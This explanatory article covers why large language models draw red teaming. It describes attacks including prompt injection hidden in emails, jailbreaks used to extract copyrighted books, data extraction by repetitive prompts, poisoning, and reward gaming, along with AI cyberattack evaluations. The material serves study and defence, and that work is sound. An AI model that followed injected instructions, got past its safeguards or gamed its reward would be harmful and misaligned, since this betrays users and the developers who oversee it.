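# Why large language models are a main target of AI red teaming, and the kinds of vulnerability they expose

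## What red teaming is and how a language model is made

Red teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail in the ways an adversary or a careless user might, so that its owners can fix the failures before anyone else finds them. In artificial intelligence, the system is very often a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then usually trained further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. A tester might try to get one of them to give instructions for a crime, or try to take over an assistant that has access to somebody's mailbox.

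The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s, and AI developers later borrowed the term from computer security.

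The meaning of red teaming has shifted in its move from the military to AI. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an organised attempt to uncover "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often with the developers taking part and often under controlled conditions. The 2023 US executive order on AI had a longer definition, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), that counts discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse among the flaws. Majumdar and colleagues think even this is too narrow, because military red teams questioned whether a plan was sound before anyone carried it out, while AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that testers tend to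 look for risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused a public row. Both criticisms seem fair, but most of the published evidence comes from red teaming in the narrower sense.

### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which makes it good for comparing models. Red teamers have no fixed list of questions and use each response to choose their next attempt. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) compares benchmarking to running a piece of software's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering a bug and writing a new test for it.

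A benchmark also covers only the kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team investigated a risk that existing datasets did not capture well, the growing persuasiveness of newer models. The team bypassed a model's refusals, connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and so built a prototype of an automated scam caller. Findings like this can later become benchmark questions. However, red teaming is labour-intensive and its results are hard to compare. If two teams put different amounts of effort into two models, their results can't be used to tell which model is safer.

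Penetration testing is more closely related to AI red teaming. Specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission, and they succeed when they gain access they should not have. An LLM red team, however, can succeed without breaking into anything. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, mostly by typing ordinary sentences. The contest counted it as a failure when a model confidently gave a wrong answer to a maths problem or leaked a (fake) credit card number.

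CSET objects that this is closer to stress testing than to what security professionals mean by red teaming, and that it overlooks attacks such as stealing the model. The objection has merit because the software around a model can also have conventional security flaws. In one AI video-processing application, Microsoft's team found an outdated media library that let an attacker reach internal resources with a crafted video file. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) concludes that AI red teaming should be treated as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming and should also test the non-AI parts of a system. On that view, a full test of an LLM product includes much of what a penetration tester would do, plus a search for harmful behaviour that occurs even when nobody has broken into the system.

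### From text to a trained model

Neural networks process numbers, so the first step in making a language model is to turn text into numbers. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. One common way to build the vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A frequent word ends up as one token, while a less common word such as "tokenizer" may become two, "token" and "izer".

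Pre-training is the first and largest training stage. Developers collect text, mostly from the web, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. The model then receives stretches of this text and, at every position, computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary being the next one. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really followed, by means of a quantity called the loss:

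$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token based on all the tokens before it. To compute the loss, we take the logarithm of each probability, flip its sign, and add up the results. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half adds 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6, so the tokens with the lowest probabilities add the most. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, a low loss means that the model gives the whole passage a high probability.

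An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in the network, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes training on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

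The loss formula has no term for truth, harm or privacy. Correctly predicting the text of a chemistry lesson lowers the loss, and so does correctly predicting a stranger's phone number. This training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, because many web pages that contain a question are lists of exercises.

Fine-tuning, meaning any later training that changes the model's behaviour, turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. It usually begins with people or other models writing good responses to sample requests. The developer then trains the model on these responses, typically with the same next-token loss, until a helpful reply becomes the likely continuation of a request. This takes far less data than pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models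 on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger models.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of learning from example answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When the feedback comes from people, they typically compare answers and say which they prefer. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the score. Feedback can also come from another model that judges the answers or a program that checks them. Checking by program works well for mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong. In each case, the score only approximates what the developer wants, so the model may learn to raise it in ways the developer didn't intend.

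Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It uses example refusals and rewards for refusing, the same methods as the rest of fine-tuning. This changes how likely the model is to refuse a given input, but it does not install a rule that the software enforces or reliably erase what the model learned in pre-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe training on human feedback as making it harder, though by no means impossible, to get past a model's refusals.

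### What the model receives in use

A deployed product contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers can also add filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and tools that let it search, run code or send messages.

Suppose a company offers an email assistant, and a customer asks it to summarise the latest message from her landlord. The company's software assembles a text containing, in order, the company's instructions (keep summaries to three sentences, be polite), a description of the available tools (search the mailbox, send a reply), and the customer's request. The model responds with a call to the mailbox tool. The software runs the search and appends the result, an email in which the landlord says the rent goes up in March and asks her to sign the attached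 form by Friday. All of this text now goes to the model as a single sequence of tokens, called the context, which is all the model has to work from besides its weights.

OpenAI publishes one such format, called harmony. Its documentation shows system settings, a developer's instructions and tool descriptions going into one conversation, which software converts into tokens. Special markers separate the parts, but the markers are tokens too. The model learns in training to obey the text after one marker and merely work on the text after another, and it can get this wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who sends an email containing hidden instructions for the assistant to show the user a malicious link.

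To write the summary, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. The same request can therefore produce a good answer ninety-nine times and a bad one once, so a tester cannot conclude much from one good answer. Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times when it checked an image generator for gender bias.

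An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps. It runs this loop for much longer, and each web page it opens and each error message it triggers enters the context and affects what it does next. Some of its outputs are actions, so its mistakes can go beyond bad text.

### Safety failures and security failures

If the summary wrongly shows the customer's rent going down, she may sign a form she would otherwise have disputed. This is a safety failure because the model causes harm without anyone attacking it. A security failure occurs when someone subverts the system, as when a stranger sends an email that makes the assistant forward her bank statements.

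Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent, using the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental garbling. It is useless against someone who changes the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new checksum, so the sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

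Security and safety are harder to separate with language models. Microsoft's team sorts its findings by impact, so stolen data and credentials count as security, while hate speech or content about self-harm counts as safety. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing hate speech has therefore carried out a security attack by Lin and colleagues' definition and caused a safety harm by Microsoft's. *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both malicious use and malfunction. None of these usages is wrong, but one organisation's count of "safety findings" may not measure the same thing as another's.

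Testers cover both kinds of failure because each can lead to the other. Lin and colleagues point out that a successful attack on a model's instructions can end in misinformation that harms an ordinary user, and that an unintended flaw, such as a predictable bias, gives an attacker something to exploit. Fixing one weakness can also create another. A user with no bad intentions may trigger the same harmful output that an attacker seeks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this probably the worse case. Their team focused on application security in 2021 but has since tested increasingly for harmful content, including by checking how a chatbot responds to a user in distress.

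### Where each weakness enters

"All models are vulnerable in all stages of their development, deployment, and use," Apostol Vassilev of NIST told Nextgov in *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025). Vassilev co-wrote a taxonomy (NIST, 2025) that classifies attacks on machine learning by criteria including the life-cycle stage they target and the attacker's goal. Verma and colleagues sort attacks on language models by the access they require. Some need only an application's text box, some need access to the documents the application will retrieve, and others need access to the model's weights or training data. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, because it is available to download, run and modify.

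The table pairs each weakness with the stage that contributes most to it, though some pairings are approximate. For example, jailbreaks happen in deployment but exploit a weakness that arises in training, and reinforcement learning is only one source of harmful behaviour that nobody asked for.

| Stage | Weakness | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Memorisation | The weights store specific passages of training text, which the model can then reproduce. |
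| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Poisoning | An attacker plants training data that changes the model's behaviour, sometimes only when a chosen trigger is present. |
| Safety training | Jailbreaks | Refusals are learned tendencies, and some inputs get the model to comply anyway. |
| Further fine-tuning, by the developer or others | Removal of safety training | More training can weaken or erase the refusals, on purpose or by accident. |
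| Reinforcement learning | Emergent harmful behaviour | The model learns harmful conduct that no attacker requested and no developer intended. |
| Deployment | Prompt injection | Text in the context makes the model follow an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's or user's. |

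## Why language models attract so much red teaming

Other technologies have weaknesses too, so weaknesses alone don't explain why red teamers spend so much time on language models. Comparing language models with conventional software and image classifiers makes the usual explanations easier to judge. Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture one label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", from a fixed list.

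| | Conventional software | Image classifier | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | Often too many to test, but programmers can read the code that handles them | Too many to test, and nobody can read the rules from the weights | Too many to test, and nobody can read the rules from the weights |
| Correct output | Usually set out in a specification | One label from a fixed list | Open-ended text or actions that someone has to judge |
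| Same input twice | Usually the same result | Usually the same result | Often a different result |
| Skill an attacker needs | Usually technical | Usually technical | Sometimes only the ability to write |
| Shared parts | Many programs reuse the same libraries | Many classifiers start from the same pre-trained network | Many products run on the same model |
| Users | Billions for the most popular programs | Mostly indirect, through other products | Hundreds of millions each week |
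| Harm from a failure | Depends on what the program controls | A wrong label and whatever follows from it | From a rude reply to help with a cyberattack |

### More inputs than anyone can test

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a user sends it a prompt of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. Each position can hold any token, so the number of possible prompts is

$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

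A machine that had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of the $10^{100}$ possible 20-token prompts. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, $10^{20}$ prompts would remain, and testing them at a million a second would take about three million years. A real context can also run to many thousands of tokens because it includes documents and tool results.

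However, the number of possible inputs can't be the whole explanation. A program that adds two 64-bit integers has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs, yet nobody worries about it, because a programmer can read the few lines of code that treat them all alike. Nobody can read a neural network's weights that way, so a good result on one input is weak evidence about the next. Image classifiers have this problem too. A classifier for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has more than $10^{362{,}000}$ possible inputs, and researchers showed more than a decade ago that pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change the label.

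The number of possible inputs therefore explains why testers of neural networks search deliberately for failures instead of trying inputs at random, but not why they prefer to test language models.

### No full definition of a correct answer

Language models differ from classifiers more clearly in their outputs. An image classifier with 1,000 labels has 1,000 possible outputs, and people agree on the right one for most pictures, so a tester can count the mistakes automatically. A 200-token reply from a language model has $10^{1000}$ possible forms. Many of them are acceptable, and which ones depends on the situation. For example, an explanation of how burglars open locks may be acceptable in a course for locksmiths but not when the user has just mentioned a neighbour who is away on holiday.

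Developers do write partial specifications. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, requires signatories to document the principles a model should follow, how it should rank different kinds of instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. Someone still has to decide whether a particular reply fits those principles. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which would be unnecessary if anyone could list all the bad behaviour in advance.

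The lack of a clear standard makes red teaming necessary, but it also makes the results uneven. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises from the early years of the field. Some had a specific goal, such as investigating risks to national security, but broad goals such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common. Broad instructions were meant to lead to varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

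Random sampling is another reason language models attract red teaming, but a weaker one than the others. It mainly adds to the work of testing, because a model can give a bad answer after many good ones, so testers have to run each promising prompt many times. A developer can turn the randomness off for a test by always taking the most probable token, and conventional programs can fail intermittently too, for instance when two processes finish in an unexpected order.

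### Attacks in ordinary language

Many attacks on language models require only a well-chosen paragraph. By contrast, fooling an image classifier usually requires calculating which pixels to change, and breaking into a conventional program usually requires understanding code, or at least running tools written by someone who does. More people can therefore attack or test language models. Feffer and colleagues describe teams of crowdworkers and event visitors, and one exercise on an early Anthropic model produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks.

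A large number of testers doesn't guarantee broad coverage. Crowdsourced teams in particular stuck to the easy harms, so Feffer and colleagues warn that harder areas may remain completely untested. Most testing is still in English, according to Majumdar and colleagues, although an attacker can write in any language the model has learned. They add that few of the employees who do the testing have much background in linguistics, law or ethics.

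A serious attack may need more than ordinary language. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two security vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections, then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and an amateur would probably not have found this attack. But Majumdar and colleagues point out that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so simple attempts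 deserve attention too.

### One model behind many products

A company that wants an email assistant, a tutoring program or a customer-service chatbot usually pays for access to an existing large model or downloads an open-weight one rather than training its own. A weakness in the model can then appear in every product built on it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the European Commission cited this dependence when it chose to concentrate on companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models underpin many other AI systems.

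Conventional software has shared parts too. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that programs use to record events, exposed a very large number of systems at once. The maintainers could find the faulty code, correct it and publish a new version, but a developer who learns of a jailbreak has no line of code to correct. More training may stop the reported version but leave a slightly different one working, and companies that run a downloaded copy may never receive the improved model. Developers therefore have reason to put more effort into finding flaws before release.

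Rare failures matter because so many people use language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each person sent one message a week, and one message in a million led to a harmful answer, there would be about 700 harmful answers every week. A test of 10,000 messages would most likely find none. Popularity makes the other reasons for red teaming more serious, but it can't explain the attention by itself, since web browsers have more users.

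### What a model can do when its safeguards fail

Jailbreaking a model with very little knowledge or ability is at worst embarrassing. As models become more capable, the same jailbreak becomes more valuable to an attacker. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, published evidence of how large this effect has become for cyberattacks.

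Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulation AISI built of the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The network had separate areas for corporate work, management and research. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login details. Its only instruction was to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research area.

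OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, after an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours cited in some headlines was the fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test.

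The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One group of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. A configuration error in a router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they didn't have to break in from outside. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

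The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these conditions, because fifteen hours of activity would give a competent security team time to notice. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not show that a model could evade such a team or reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the favourable conditions can't fully explain the success. Haigh also said that many real companies may have weaker security than the simulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In a post quoted by The Jakarta Post, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and it expects that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results.

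Other tests also show rapid improvement, with limits. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, including a small, weakly defended one. The institute reported that the model failed to complete another network, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers. The security company Irregular later asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category.

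AISI had turned the safeguards off for Zero Energy, so it measured capability and not how well the safeguards work. It does show what an attacker could gain by getting past them. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, although protections were improving. Safeguards on a company's own servers also can't protect an open-weight model that someone else is running. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the leading models by four to six months.

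A language model has a range of abilities for an attacker to unlock that an image classifier lacks. Conventional hacking tools can do serious damage, but only through the functions their programmers gave them. In AISI's test, the models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar defences, designed experiments and built their own tools. These abilities, together with the lack of a clear standard for outputs, best explain why language models get more red teaming than other neural networks.

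### Where the law requires it

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, also requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by harms that can spread through the products built on it, so the shared use of models is one reason it regulates their developers directly.

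The Act leaves the details to other documents, mainly the code of practice that the European Commission released in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, as CSET explains, but gives a company a way to show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of providers under Article 55, according to the European Commission.

Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art. The code lists red teaming as one example, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, so a company has some choice of method. But its safeguards must be sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, and it's hard to see how a company could demonstrate this without trying such attacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*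 (2025) summarises an appendix as also requiring testers to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, so a weak attempt that finds nothing would not be enough.

Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report with the results of every relevant evaluation and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. After release, it must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. The company may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, using criteria that it writes itself but must justify.

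Rules elsewhere have been less demanding or have not lasted. The 2023 US executive order on AI required some developers to share the results of their red-team safety tests with the government, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the order is no longer in force. CAISI worked on ChatGPT Agent under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. It justifies separate guidance for AI by citing risks that differ from those of ordinary software, including poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection.

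### Testing the model or the whole system

Article 55 requires adversarial testing "of the model", and critics think too much red teaming already covers only the model. Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect how it works inside an application, how people use it and how its outputs affect the world. They propose one level of red teaming for the model and another for the whole system, from the first idea to its retirement. At the start of a project, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. During design, it would examine how users might come to rely too much on the system and whether the planned monitoring would detect a failure.

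Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, what testers should examine or what should happen to the results. Only three of the six cases they studied led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. They accept that red teaming can be useful inside companies, but they think that offering it as the answer to every safety concern comes close to "security theater". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* observes that companies often advertise new products as red-teamed, which reassures the public, governments and investors. Language models may therefore attract red teaming partly because companies benefit from being able to say they tested them.

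The ChatGPT Agent case supports the critics' argument for testing systems. A team would have missed the conventional vulnerabilities if it had tested only the model, and might have dismissed them as harmless if it had tested only the conventional software. Zero Energy also supports the critics, for a different reason: a model's ability to attack a network doesn't show whether an attack would succeed against a defended one.

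Defenders of model-level testing can reply that a flaw in a shared model may affect many of the products built on it. If a model tends to follow instructions hidden in documents, its developer could find the problem once and reduce it for hundreds of companies, which would otherwise each have to discover it themselves. Some attacks also work on models from different developers. AISI's finding that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested is consistent with this argument, although it doesn't show that the same bypass worked on all of them.

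This is a good reason to test models thoroughly, but not to test only the model. Some practitioners already go further, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the aim of AI red teaming is to imitate real attacks on complete systems. With the email assistant, the model's developer can measure how often the model follows instructions hidden in a message, but only the company that built the assistant can check whether it sends replies without asking, which other accounts it can reach, and whether customers read the landlord's email themselves before they sign the form.

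## Memorised training data that a model can be made to repeat

If a web page in the training data contains someone's phone number, the finished model may complete the number when a user types the words that came before it. Getting a model to output training text that it has memorised is called extraction. (An assistant that leaks an email it has just opened has a different problem, because the email was in its context and not in its weights.)

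### Why training stores some passages word for word

Most of what a model learns from predicting text is general. Learning grammar and common phrases lowers the loss on millions of passages at once, but no general rule predicts the digits of a phone number. Suppose a page contains a seven-digit number and each digit is one token. A model that can only guess gives each digit a probability of one in ten, which adds 2.3 to the loss per digit, or about 16 for the whole number. Training can reduce this loss only by making those digits more probable after the words that precede them, and it adjusts the weights in that direction each time the page comes up.

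A single adjustment to a model's weights during training usually has little effect, but the adjustments add up when the same text appears on hundreds of pages. This is why models often memorise software licences, famous quotations and popular books. Larger models can memorise more because they have more weights to store such details. A longer prompt also makes memorised text easier to extract, because fewer passages could plausibly follow it.

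Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured all three effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They studied GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public 825 GB text collection. They gave each model the start of a training passage, had it choose the most probable token at every step, and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Their main sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so its percentages are useful for comparisons but don't show how much of the Pile the models memorised.

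In this sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. The models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times in the training data, and each doubling of the number of copies raised the share by roughly the same amount.

Larger models are also better at guessing text they have not memorised, so the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Good guessing therefore explains only a small part of the result. From a random sample of the Pile, the team estimated that at least 1% of the collection could be extracted from the 6-billion-parameter model.

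A 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile could not store all of it. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 12 GB, and the Pile is nearly 70 times larger, which is more than compression can make up for. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates a model's capacity, the total number of bits it can memorise. Its predictions of total memorisation for texts of different lengths had an average error of 1.7%. Such an estimate gives an upper limit on total memorisation, but doesn't show whether the model has memorised a particular book.

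### How researchers define extraction

A passage counts as extractable memorisation if the model has stored it and someone can find a prompt that makes the model output it. Discoverable memorisation is narrower and easier to test, but the tester needs the training text. Testers usually give the model the first half of a 100-token passage from that text and check whether it produces the second half word for word. Developers have the text to do this, but attackers often don't. Carlini and colleagues still concluded that a proper privacy audit needs prompts taken from the training data, because no known technique found all the memorised text without them.

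The usual test also makes only one attempt, with randomness turned off, but most products choose tokens at random and let users try again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a passage as $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent attempts have a probability of at least $p$ of producing it at least once.

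Let $q$ be the probability that a single attempt produces the whole passage. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it falls quickly with length: if each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, $q$ is only about 0.5%. The chance that one attempt fails is $1-q$, and the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-q)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

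With $q = 0.1\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. A passage that appears in one reply in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts. Ten attempts would give only about a 1% chance, and a 90% chance would take about 2,300 attempts. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate $q$ in a single run, but commercial services usually don't provide that access.

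Hayes and colleagues tried this on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. The usual test extracted 3.07% of them from Pythia 12B, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, but repeated random sampling could extract up to 16.07%. Random sampling can extract passages that the usual test misses, as in one example where the correct token at one point was only the second most probable. Always taking the most probable token never reproduced that passage, but random sampling reproduced all of it in 16.2% of attempts.

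The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the usual test but less under repeated sampling. The usual test can overstate the risk when a user makes only a few attempts.

A model might produce some text by luck over a very large number of attempts, so the team also tested emails that the models had not seen in training. For 4.4% of the training emails, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of generating the email within 500,000 attempts, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails. An attacker still has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which is often possible with phone and credit card numbers because the attacker can check them elsewhere.

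### From scattered passages to whole books

The first well-known extraction study of a large language model used GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues recount that the researchers queried the model and identified by hand 600 memorised examples from its 40 GB training set. This showed that extraction was possible, but the count was only a lower limit on what GPT-2 had memorised.

Chatbots are harder to test because further training has taught them to answer a user rather than continue a text. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr got around this with an early version of ChatGPT. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a simple repetitive prompt made the model emit training data unrelated to the prompt. Nasr's team counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text that was probably in the training set, and the longest was slightly over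 4,000 characters.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books to measure how much of each book a model had memorised. It moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculating at each step the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens. A probability of at least 0.1% counted as extraction.

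Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel, so a low average gives little reassurance about a particular book. When the researchers gave it the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, it regenerated the 304-page book almost exactly. They could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, from any model.

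As a control, the team ran the test on books published after Llama's training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the *Harry Potter* results.

Commercial models have safeguards that downloaded ones lack. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They supplied a short piece of each book's opening and repeatedly asked for more. Two of the models complied straight away, and the other two first needed a jailbreak. The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

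| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. Most attempts to extract books still in copyright yielded 10% or less of the text. However, the team extracted at least 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them in copyright. The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 still amounts to about 3,200 words. An attempt to extract a novel from July 2025 failed at the first step; none of the models could have been trained on it.

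Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the same percentages may not apply to them.

### Memory or good guessing

A near-exact copy of a 100-word passage is strong evidence of memorisation, but a short match may not be. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced 10-token endings it had not seen in training about 24% as often as endings it had seen. A study that counted every such match as memorisation would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

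They propose comparing each suspected training passage with similar passages that the model can't have seen. Suppose there are $N$ comparison passages and the model finds $k$ of them at least as probable as the suspected one. The test then calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{N+1}$$

With 999 comparison passages and $k = 0$, the result is 0.001. If the comparison passages are a fair match, an unseen passage would get a result that low at most once in a thousand tests.

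Under this approach, a passage may be memorised even though nobody could extract it in practice. For some books, a 50-token passage counts as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gives it a probability of just $10^{-27}$. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues would reserve "extractable" for memorised text that is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. A passage with $q = 0.1\%$ would not qualify if an attacker could make only 1,000 attempts, but it might with 5,000, which would give a 99% chance of success.

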